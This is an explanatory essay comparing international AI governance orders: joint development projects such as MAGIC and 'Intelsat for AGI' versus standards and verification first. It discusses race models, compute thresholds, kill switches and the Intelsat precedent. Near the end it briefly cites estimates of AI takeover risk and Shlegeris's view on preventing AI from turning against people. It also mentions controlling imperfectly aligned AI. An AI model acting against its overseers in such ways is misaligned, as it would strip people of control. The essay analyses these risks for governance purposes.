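# Joint AI Development or International Oversight First: The Dispute over Order

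## Joint projects, oversight bodies and the possible orders

Proposals for the international governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to centre on one of two kinds of institution. A joint development project is an organisation through which several states fund, own and oversee the building of advanced AI. An oversight body sets standards for AI developers or for states and checks that they keep them, but builds no advanced AI itself. Some authors want only one of these institutions. Others want both and must say which should come first, since founding one may make the other easier or harder to establish later.

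Joint projects and oversight bodies both respond to the worry that national law may not contain the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Several are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why national law may not be enough. Harm crosses borders, so a state that regulates its own developers well can still suffer when somebody abroad uses a model to write malicious code or design a toxic chemical. And a government that hopes to gain an edge over its rivals through AI has a motive to regulate lightly.

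The slogan for a joint project, "CERN for AI", is older than the one for an oversight body, "IAEA for AI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *CERN for AI* (2025). "IAEA for AI" became popular in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed an agency of that kind for efforts to build superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts. Carnegie itself expected several overlapping institutions, with no single one in charge.

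### What each institution would do

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954. Its members jointly fund machines that none could afford alone. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes CERN's council as giving each member state one vote and two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists. A joint AI project on this pattern would own data centres, employ researchers and train models, and it would answer to a council of governments. The council would also have to decide who may use the results, which is a much more sensitive question than who may read a physics paper. The comparison is misleading because CERN does fundamental science and has never had to overtake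 private companies or stop them from working.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards, which states then write into their own law. It also sends inspectors to check that states comply with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts the IAEA, which monitors and verifies, with CERN, which mainly does research. An AI version of the IAEA would write standards for training and releasing frontier models, inspect data centres or audit national regulators, and report breaches. It might also police red lines, the capabilities or actions that an agreement forbids. The comparison with the IAEA is misleading here because inspectors can count and weigh enriched uranium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

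Researchers who classify international AI institutions separate joint development from oversight. Ho and colleagues place frontier AI development among scientific and technological functions, and standard-setting, monitoring and the control of inputs among rulemaking and enforcement functions. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists joint research and the enforcement of standards as two of its seven models. Neither work treats the separation as absolute. The review raises the possibility of a hybrid with a dual mandate and gives the IAEA as an example, since the agency both promotes and polices nuclear energy. Ho and colleagues cite the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for an organisation that holds a dangerous technology and gives others access to it.

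### Compute, training runs, weights and verification

Much of the argument about order depends on what an outsider can see and count, so a little technical vocabulary is unavoidable.

Developers create a model through a training run, in which specialised chips process enormous quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The largest runs use many thousands of chips. Compute is the computing power these chips supply, both for training and for running the finished model. Most institutions cannot obtain the amounts required. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 European blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, estimated that the €400 million ceiling on compute for one of the EU's "AI factories" would buy and connect about 5,000 cutting-edge Nvidia chips. At the time, OpenAI and other private companies were building clusters of more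 than 100,000.

Model weights are the numbers that training leaves behind. Whoever copies them has the model, without paying for the run that produced it. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, observes that because weights are only a list of numbers, keeping them secret and keeping them safe from theft come to the same thing. (Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, does not extend this to the organisation that holds them. Brundage wants the weights locked away and the project itself open to view.)

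Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, through inspections, records of who owns which chips, and monitoring of data centres. The *Lawfare* article sets a demanding test, requiring states to be able to confirm that others comply and to be confident that they would notice if one did not.

Chips and data centres are suited to oversight because they are physical and expensive, and governments already control some of the trade in them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales to China of certain AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Copies of a trained model's weights are far harder to trace, so an inspector can check more before and during a training run than after it.

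Even that advantage may fade. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and a rule that covers only the biggest data centres would not apply to it.

### The meanings of "CERN for AI"

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want different things. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label, and found four purposes among them: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project that builds frontier models. Three broader categories are enough to understand most of the dispute over order.

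Joint development can mean a merger, in which the leading developers, or the states behind them, combine their efforts in a single project while everyone else stops or falls far behind. Brundage describes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort, which would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. The appeal is that there is less to control when the most advanced development happens in one project, or very few, and that a project with a long lead can slow down when a safety problem turns up.

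Proposals for a merged project differ on what would lead other developers to stop. Brundage relies mostly on the size of the project's lead. The proposal for a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would instead outlaw high-risk frontier development by anyone else. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has also connected joint development with a pause. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every other company agreed to one, he answered "I think so", and spoke of his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter, puts it under the heading of a CERN for AI.

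In a second sense, common in Brussels, the phrase means a new public laboratory that tries to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has called for one. The Centre for Future Generations worked out a detailed design, with an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable, scale up promising approaches, and build applications and hardware. Its designers want it to be able to advance the frontier eventually, though not necessarily from the start. The plan would not require any American or Chinese company to stop, and its budget is modest compared with theirs. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

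People also disagree about whether such plans deserve CERN's name. Cairne, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, argued in Science|Business that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. Its criteria include a founding treaty between governments, purely public funding, and independence from any single nation or organisation, including the Commission.

The phrase can also mean a safety research centre. Chatham House discusses one that would coordinate international research, produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little reason to supply, and leave building frontier systems to others. It would need its own computing facilities and privileged access to companies' models. Chatham House sees a difficulty with access, because the centre would depend on commercial laboratories to share what they would rather keep private, and would probably learn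 of new developments late. Ho and colleagues describe a similar body for safety research, the "AI Safety Project", which is the only one of their four institutions that they liken to CERN.

Some projects called "CERN for AI" fit none of these. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that the name is also used for the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), a Swiss initiative that pools compute, data and talent for work on climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid.

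The dispute over order is mainly about the merger. It is the only kind of joint project meant to control dangerous AI by reducing the number of developers, so only its supporters can argue that it would do some of the inspectors' work. A catch-up laboratory owned by several states is also a joint development project, but by itself it adds a developer. It becomes relevant to the dispute when its backers expect it to become the place where frontier development happens. A safety research centre is barely relevant, because states could found one before, during or after negotiations on anything else.

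### Five possible orders

Brundage lists "the order of operations" among the matters that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open. The main possibilities are these.

| Order | What states set up first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Project first | A joint development project | General international standards and verification, later or never |
| Oversight first | Agreed standards and working verification | A joint development project, if states still want one |
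| Both in one treaty | The project and the oversight body together | The two grow side by side |
| Alternating steps | A limited measure of one kind, such as a shared secure data centre | A limited measure of the other kind, such as reporting of chip sales, and so on in turn |
| Oversight only | Agreed standards and verification | No joint development project |

MAGIC belongs in the top row, as do proposals modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium. An oversight-first order might begin with a treaty on red lines, then add an inspection agency, and only then move to shared development. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a clear example of a treaty that combines oversight with joint development. An international agency would monitor compute, and only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import chips in large numbers. A shared facility would carry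 out all frontier training runs and release its models under the agency's supervision. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also combines the two, with a US-led development partnership alongside three forms of regulation and control. At the oversight end of the range, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system that certifies whole jurisdictions and has no common laboratory.

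The rows are less distinct in practice. Oversight first and oversight only begin with the same steps, so a government could agree to those steps without deciding which of the two it favours. A project-first order can still include checks. The founders would presumably guard their own buildings, audit their own staff and let members monitor each other's work, but they would postpone a general system that also covers developers outside the project. The order of steps within a project is also a choice. Brundage would have members build secure chips and data centres and agree on a safety plan before they pool their efforts to make AI more capable.

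The choice among the five turns on four questions:

1. Can a joint project control dangerous AI if nobody is yet able to verify what developers outside it are doing?
2. Which states and companies would join, and does the order change their reasons for joining?
3. Which order does more to prevent proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI, or of the means to build it, to more states or groups?
4. Who holds bargaining power at each stage: the states that own the chips and host the leading companies, or the states whose consent the arrangement needs?

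## The case for starting with a joint project

Supporters of starting with a joint project argue that rivalry makes AI developers cut corners on safety, and that a single developer without rivals would have less reason to do so. If a few outsiders kept going anyway, a long lead would still give the project room to slow down. Governments can also guard and supervise one organisation more easily than a dozen. If all of this is right, a joint project would make much of the inspectors' work unnecessary, and states that wait for a working inspectorate lose time while the race gets worse.

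### How a monopoly is supposed to buy time

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put part of this reasoning into a mathematical model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. If it is not safe, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

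Suppose the teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can either accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s on average, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat only if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So a leader who wants to stay ahead can be no safer than Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2 (Δ = 0.2), the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A lead of 0.6 lowers the chance to 40 per cent. With no runner-up, the leader can choose perfect safety. Lowering enmity also helps, since halving e doubles the safety possible with a lead of 0.2. The model assumes that teams know how to build safe AI and lack only the time. Nobody knows whether that holds for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

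*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the same pressure would affect real developers. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely. A race shortens the time for safety research, pulls money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to share what they learn. The number of developers also matters, because when each can decide to go ahead, the least cautious one decides for everybody. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

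There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved the player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied the race. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support their preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, and a separate measure of risk appetite did not predict their choices.

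An exploratory analysis was more favorable to the theory, but it gives only mild support to the idea that being ahead makes a player more cautious. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and a player who was ahead tended to play more safely than one who was behind. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The experiment also leaves out what makes a race to AGI most alarming, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

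Even if racing is as harmful as the model implies, a merger may not be the only remedy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. They therefore reject the view that the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, rivals could slow down separately. A single project also removes less competition than one might expect, because teams inside it can still race each other. This point comes from *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, the Oxford research group that has produced most of the detailed work on project-first designs. The paper adds that competition between companies has some good effects, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety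 research to look responsible. A single project is fairly compared with several well-regulated companies, and its advantage over them is smaller.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made a well-known national version of the argument about leads in June 2024. He argued that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of that lead to get safety right. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This also puts the builder before the general rules, although Aschenbrenner's builder is one country. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington might not care much about a safety regime once it was ahead. Sharing the project among several governments partly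 addresses the worry about a dictator, but does little to reduce the risk that a frightened outsider attacks.

Forethought considers the period between human-level and superintelligent AI the crucial time to slow down, because that is when AI first threatens human survival and when safety work is particularly valuable. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a great deal. Slightly paradoxically, speeding up now can be the cautious choice if it lengthens that lead, because the leader can then go slowly later.

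The recommendation fails if rivals speed up by the same amount. China might respond to a merged Western project by merging its own efforts, and might do so faster. A government that founded a project to beat China would also find it awkward to explain why the project should pause for six months at the decisive moment. Forethought concluded that centralising Western development was probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stressed its uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues add that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were racing to superintelligence. If it isn't racing, a merger presented as a way to beat China could prompt it to start.

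The last argument is that a single project would be easier to secure and supervise. It would have fewer systems to defend than several projects would, and it could draw on the protection that governments give their own secrets, although it would also be a more tempting target for thieves. Supervisors would have one set of books and one chain of command to watch. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists safeguards they might install, including an internal audit beyond ordinary government oversight, a team separate from the managers that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and a unit that would develop technology for verifying future international agreements. A supporter of starting with a joint project could reasonably argue that this last unit would help create the oversight that is supposed to come later.

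### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

The idea of handing a dangerous technology to an international monopoly goes back to the start of the nuclear age. Rendall and colleagues trace it to the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans for atomic energy, and remark that the AI versions face some of the same obstacles. The purest AI version is MAGIC. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give it four defining features:

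- **Exclusive.** MAGIC is the only institution in the world that may develop advanced AI.
- **Safety-focused.** Its task is to build AI as safely as possible, however long that takes.
- **Secure.** It is among the most heavily protected sites on Earth, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet and its scientists working in separate compartments under background checks.
- **Collective.** Member states support it jointly and share the benefits.

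Many oversight proposals rely on testing a model after its developer has finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues consider that too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, and somebody must be able to stop the run. This is why proponents of a joint project prefer a monopoly to an inspectorate. The concern is a good reason to monitor training as it happens, but a weaker reason to allow only one developer, since an inspector with the power to stop a run could, in principle, do the same job at several.

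MAGIC's exclusivity depends on a moratorium. Every signatory would ban training runs above a set amount of compute outside MAGIC and order cloud-computing companies to refuse them. Members would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules, and might keep a directory of chips. MAGIC would lower the threshold as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for powerful models. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before. Signatories would be responsible for verifying one another's enforcement, so the plan depends on their ability to do so.

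Researchers at the laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make equally capable versions that they could prove safe. They would move on to something stronger only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be scientific. Hausenloy and colleagues mention extensions of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and possible medical advances. General-purpose systems would come later.

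MAGIC is therefore deliberately slow, which conflicts with the idea of a calming lead. A laboratory that halts until it has a proof of safety is unlikely to stay far ahead of anyone who ignores the ban. For this reason, *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also proposes MAGIC, pairs it with a global cap on compute, which is meant to let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. MAGIC needs no lead as long as the ban holds, but it would have none to fall back on if the ban failed.

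Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Safer designs may be less capable and take longer to develop. Several different research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory, so they are open to a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be less secure. Wide membership makes the moratorium more effective but secrets harder to keep, so they would let many states join it while admitting few people to the most advanced research.

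The MAGIC proposal explicitly does not address its largest difficulty, which is whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. It does sketch a path in which the United States and a small group of other countries that together host most advanced development would first impose national bans. These bans would become the basis for a treaty, and the treaty would found MAGIC. Considerable prohibition would therefore come before the joint project, even if an international inspectorate would not.

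### Intelsat for AGI: a project built around American interests

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, starts with what is feasible and designs an international project to fit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains his proposal and a draft treaty. The proposal defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant human experts. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, and no single country to end up in control of superintelligence. He thinks most of the benefit comes from those two things. The design is called "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite consortium.

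The joint project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because making advanced chips depends on these countries. Taiwan matters at least as much for chips, but it would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes Chinese participation more likely. It could join later under the name Chinese Taipei. China would also be invited to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse that.

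Members invest money and receive equity, and voting follows equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally among countries, half by population |
| Non-founding members, including companies and individuals | 23% | Bought in stages; only countries vote |

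The eight junior founders would hold an average of just under 2 per cent each. A simple majority would decide ordinary business. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Members would agree to end frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Above that threshold, a member could train a model only with the project's approval and under oversight to confirm that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The ban is narrower than MAGIC's. A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill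 is unsure whether developers can separate the two.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, instead of employing a large scientific staff of its own. To get decisively ahead, it would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

If compute costs fall tenfold every two years, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an outsider who keeps spending at the old level would need about two years to match a training run ten times larger, and about one year to match a run three times larger. Rivals with growing budgets would catch up sooner. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, so a lead of that length would be useful. But it would run out, and the project would have to keep paying for larger runs to renew it.

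Rising costs are a reason to start soon. Based on recent trends, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments might be able to put that much into one project, but it would be very hard to get any parliament to approve ten times as much. If states spend the next few years negotiating standards, the merger will become more expensive.

Building on this scale would bring AGI sooner, a drawback MacAskill accepts. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, explains why in a footnote. Once AI systems can do research, far more labour will be available for safety work, so time after that point is worth more than time before it. Even imperfectly aligned systems could be controlled or paid if they are only about as capable as people. Anyone who doubts that such systems would do honest safety work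 should find this trade-off much less attractive, because it gives up years of human preparation in exchange for months of research by AI systems.

MacAskill also proposes benefits for countries that stay out of the project but are "in good standing", meaning that they have verifiably not trained models above the threshold without permission and have not attacked members, by cyber attack or otherwise. These countries would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, part of the 10 per cent of equity, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. In the race model, these benefits lower e, because losing is less bad when the winner shares. They work only if outsiders believe that the project will keep its promises once it has superintelligence.

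Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking everything once AGI exists. Half of the project's compute would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking the model would require at least two-thirds of them. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse shared kill switches, and mentions a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

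The structure is explicitly temporary, and members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if progress after AGI is fast enough, the organisation that builds it could become a world government in practice without anyone deciding that it should. It also argues that designing a good world government in advance is very hard, and that people will do better after more thought and with AI's help.

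The same worry leads MacAskill and Rose Hadshar to prefer several governments to one. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar 2026) offers a deliberately simple calculation. If the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but the same political trend could affect several allied countries at once. It also assumes that four leaders would be needed, which depends on how well the kill switches and divided weights work. Involving several governments would still lower the risk, but the 0.16 per cent figure is too uncertain to be reassuring.

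MacAskill calls an international AGI project "tentatively" feasible and desirable, describes the note as unfinished, and does not plan to continue the line of research it belongs to. In the newsletter version, MacAskill is more hesitant than in the first draft, and puts more weight on the possibilities that AI improving its own software will have fairly muted effects and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Either would reduce the need for a monopoly. MacAskill is more confident that somebody should work out a good version of the project in advance, in case a shock suddenly makes governments want one.

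### What the original Intelsat did

The claim that a joint project is feasible relies heavily on the precedent of Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Hadshar and MacAskill, recounts its history.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the Americans were ahead. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962 and created COMSAT, a private company with public duties, to build the system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in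 April 1965, and by 1969 its network covered the globe, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The interim agreements suited the Americans. Each member's share of the votes was based on its use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and its share would fall as others joined, but never below 50.5 per cent. COMSAT managed the network. The Americans needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, so they had to win over at least some Europeans. For decisions about budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

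In return the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks on definitive agreements opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. Everyone had expected the American position to weaken as others caught up technically, and the American negotiators had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took business from it, and it became a private company in 2001.

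Hadshar and MacAskill infer that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology and achieve their goals, and that the leading country can gain from sharing. The United States had the technology and money to go it alone, and its allies had put no substantial pressure on it, but a system imposed by Washington would have won fewer friends in the developing world. Weighted votes with special majorities let the United States keep control while giving its partners some influence.

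The speed of the process is its most relevant feature for the dispute over order. The interim agreements came only two years after the Act, although Washington had held no talks with other countries before it. Hadshar and MacAskill attribute this speed to American urgency, a small negotiating group that left out the UN, and the decision to postpone hard questions. Starting with a joint project similarly means founding the organisation on rough terms and settling its permanent constitution once it works.

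Hadshar and MacAskill also credit Intelsat with changing satellite technology. The likely alternative was a network of medium-altitude satellites owned by AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which would have served mainly rich countries. The US government pushed instead for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which needed cheaper ground stations and could cover poorer countries. A joint AI project could likewise favour some kinds of AI over others. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat should be considered as one model for governing AGI, but they do not claim that a joint project is the right approach.

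### Would joint management lose the lead?

A lead gives the project extra time only if the project stays ahead, and committees of governments tend to be slow. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks. He fears incompetence as well as delay, since a badly run project might lose control of its own AI. Merging rival laboratories could also reduce innovation.

MacAskill's answer is to keep the partner countries out of most decisions. Forethought says other countries would have meaningful influence over a relatively small number of questions, and the United States would run the project from day to day. Experienced companies would do the technical work. Intelsat offers some support for this arrangement, because an American company ran it when it was moving fastest and members seldom had to fight over a vote.

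The answer is plausible for a project that already exists, but each decision the allies give up makes the project more like an American one with foreign investors, even as it speeds the work up. The safeguards that justify calling the project international apply only at a few points. One of these is the deployment of a model, when delay would do the most harm and disagreement is most likely.

Founding the project also takes time, and two years was quick for a treaty organisation in the 1960s. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that if AGI arrives within five years there will be little time to set up anything. They also accept that negotiations might go more slowly now, because the United States depends on its allies for chips and they can hold out for better terms. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* concludes that AGI development should stay in one or more companies whose shares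 investors worldwide can buy, within a framework set by government. It presents this as more practical than copying CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. That may well be true, but a plan that allows several companies to continue gives up the single builder, and so loses most of the argument that a monopoly gains time.

### A far less dangerous technology

Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television, and nobody thought they might end civilisation or cost a country its independence. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that AGI will have much greater military importance. The American armed forces built their own satellite systems for classified messages, but export rules on military technology still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information. The same AGI model might write software, plan battles and break into networks, so there may be no harmless civilian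 version to share.

They reply that a small membership would ease the problem. The Five Eyes countries already share intelligence, and an outer circle of members could have less access to the technology. AI might help monitor whether anyone was using the project's models for military purposes. They also argue that higher stakes can help negotiations, because it is worth accepting poor terms to get even a small share of an enormous benefit. These arguments make a club of close allies look possible, but they give less support to the larger claim that the club could calm a race, since the country most likely to race against it would be outside, or in the outer circle with limited access.

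Intelsat's near-monopoly was also easier to keep than a joint AI project's would be, because a rival needed a rocket, which AI training doesn't require. In the West, the United States controlled the launchers until Europe developed Ariane in 1979, and it barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. A rival's satellite would also have been hard to hide once it was in orbit.

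Intelsat also had a different purpose. The United States founded it to get a network into orbit quickly and score a victory in the space race, so its commercial, political and technical aims all favoured speed. An AGI project would have to move fast enough to stay ahead, then stop while it still had a lead and its investors were waiting for returns. Intelsat shows that allies can build something together quickly, but it never had to hold back a working technology because its own engineers were afraid of it.

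## The case for starting with standards and verification

People who want oversight first are mostly concerned with holding a technology back, which Intelsat never had to do. They usually propose setting red lines now, then creating a body to verify them, and starting a joint project later, if at all. Some regard the campaign for a "CERN for AI" as a distraction because it takes up political attention that a treaty needs.

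Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), initiated the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched in September 2025. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation more likely. Segerie (2026) reports that twelve Nobel laureates have endorsed the appeal.

### A dilemma for joint projects

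Supporters of putting oversight first argue that governments probably won't found the kind of joint project that would make the world much safer, and that any project they might found would do little for safety.

The realistic kind is the catch-up laboratory that European politicians usually have in mind, which would add another developer some way behind the others. Its backers also have aims other than restraint. The Centre for Future Generations expects the EU, member countries and private partners to provide most of the money for its European laboratory, and licensing technology and renting out compute to bring in more. It hopes the laboratory will help Europe stay competitive and lead in fields such as climate change and cybersecurity. A laboratory that earns money from licences seems unlikely to halt development. The idea has also lost at least one supporter for other reasons. In a reader's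 comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, a co-author of one "CERN for AI" piece reported having moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier.

The kind of joint development that would help is a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a pause for all other developers. Some supporters of oversight first would gladly back this, but they doubt it will be on offer, because the heads of these companies are rivals who would have to give up control. Even Mistral, a French developer well behind the frontier, would probably resist being absorbed. Founding a new public body looks much easier, and these supporters point out that the European Commission set up its AI Office without much trouble.

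That comparison makes oversight look easier than it is. The AI Office is part of an institution whose authority 27 states had already accepted, whereas an IAEA for AI would need the consent of governments that are under no such authority. A fairer comparison is between the merger and a body that can inspect the same companies' data centres. Inspection still looks easier, since the companies would stay in business and their owners would keep them, but the difference is smaller.

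Calling a joint project unrealistic is also a forecast about politics, which can change quickly. MacAskill wants a design ready in case a shock makes governments want such a project. But the same shock would presumably make a treaty on red lines easier too, so it gives no particular reason to start with the project. The charge that the project distracts from a treaty is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the two campaigns compete for the same ministers, money and time. Many supporters of a European laboratory mainly want technological independence and would not otherwise be lobbying for a treaty, so their campaign may take little away from the treaty effort.

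### Enforcement as the bottleneck

A safety research centre could be set up without a merger and would presumably do some good. Supporters of oversight first give it low priority because they think the main thing missing is enforcement. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that good practices already exist but companies fail to apply them because nobody forces them to. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to assemble a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended this for years, and the US government included it in its AI Action Plan, but it is still not compulsory. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who used to think that preventing AI from turning against people would take a brilliant insight. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove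 much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or will to carry out.

SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies manage risk, gives Anthropic the top score, 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score 59 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal without new ideas. No company has earned the remaining 41 points, and some of them may depend on things that nobody yet knows how to do.

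Segerie also cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, who tried to estimate how much political will affects the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. These are one person's guesses, and they don't support one order over the other, because a merged project with a ban on outsiders would need a strong agreement too.

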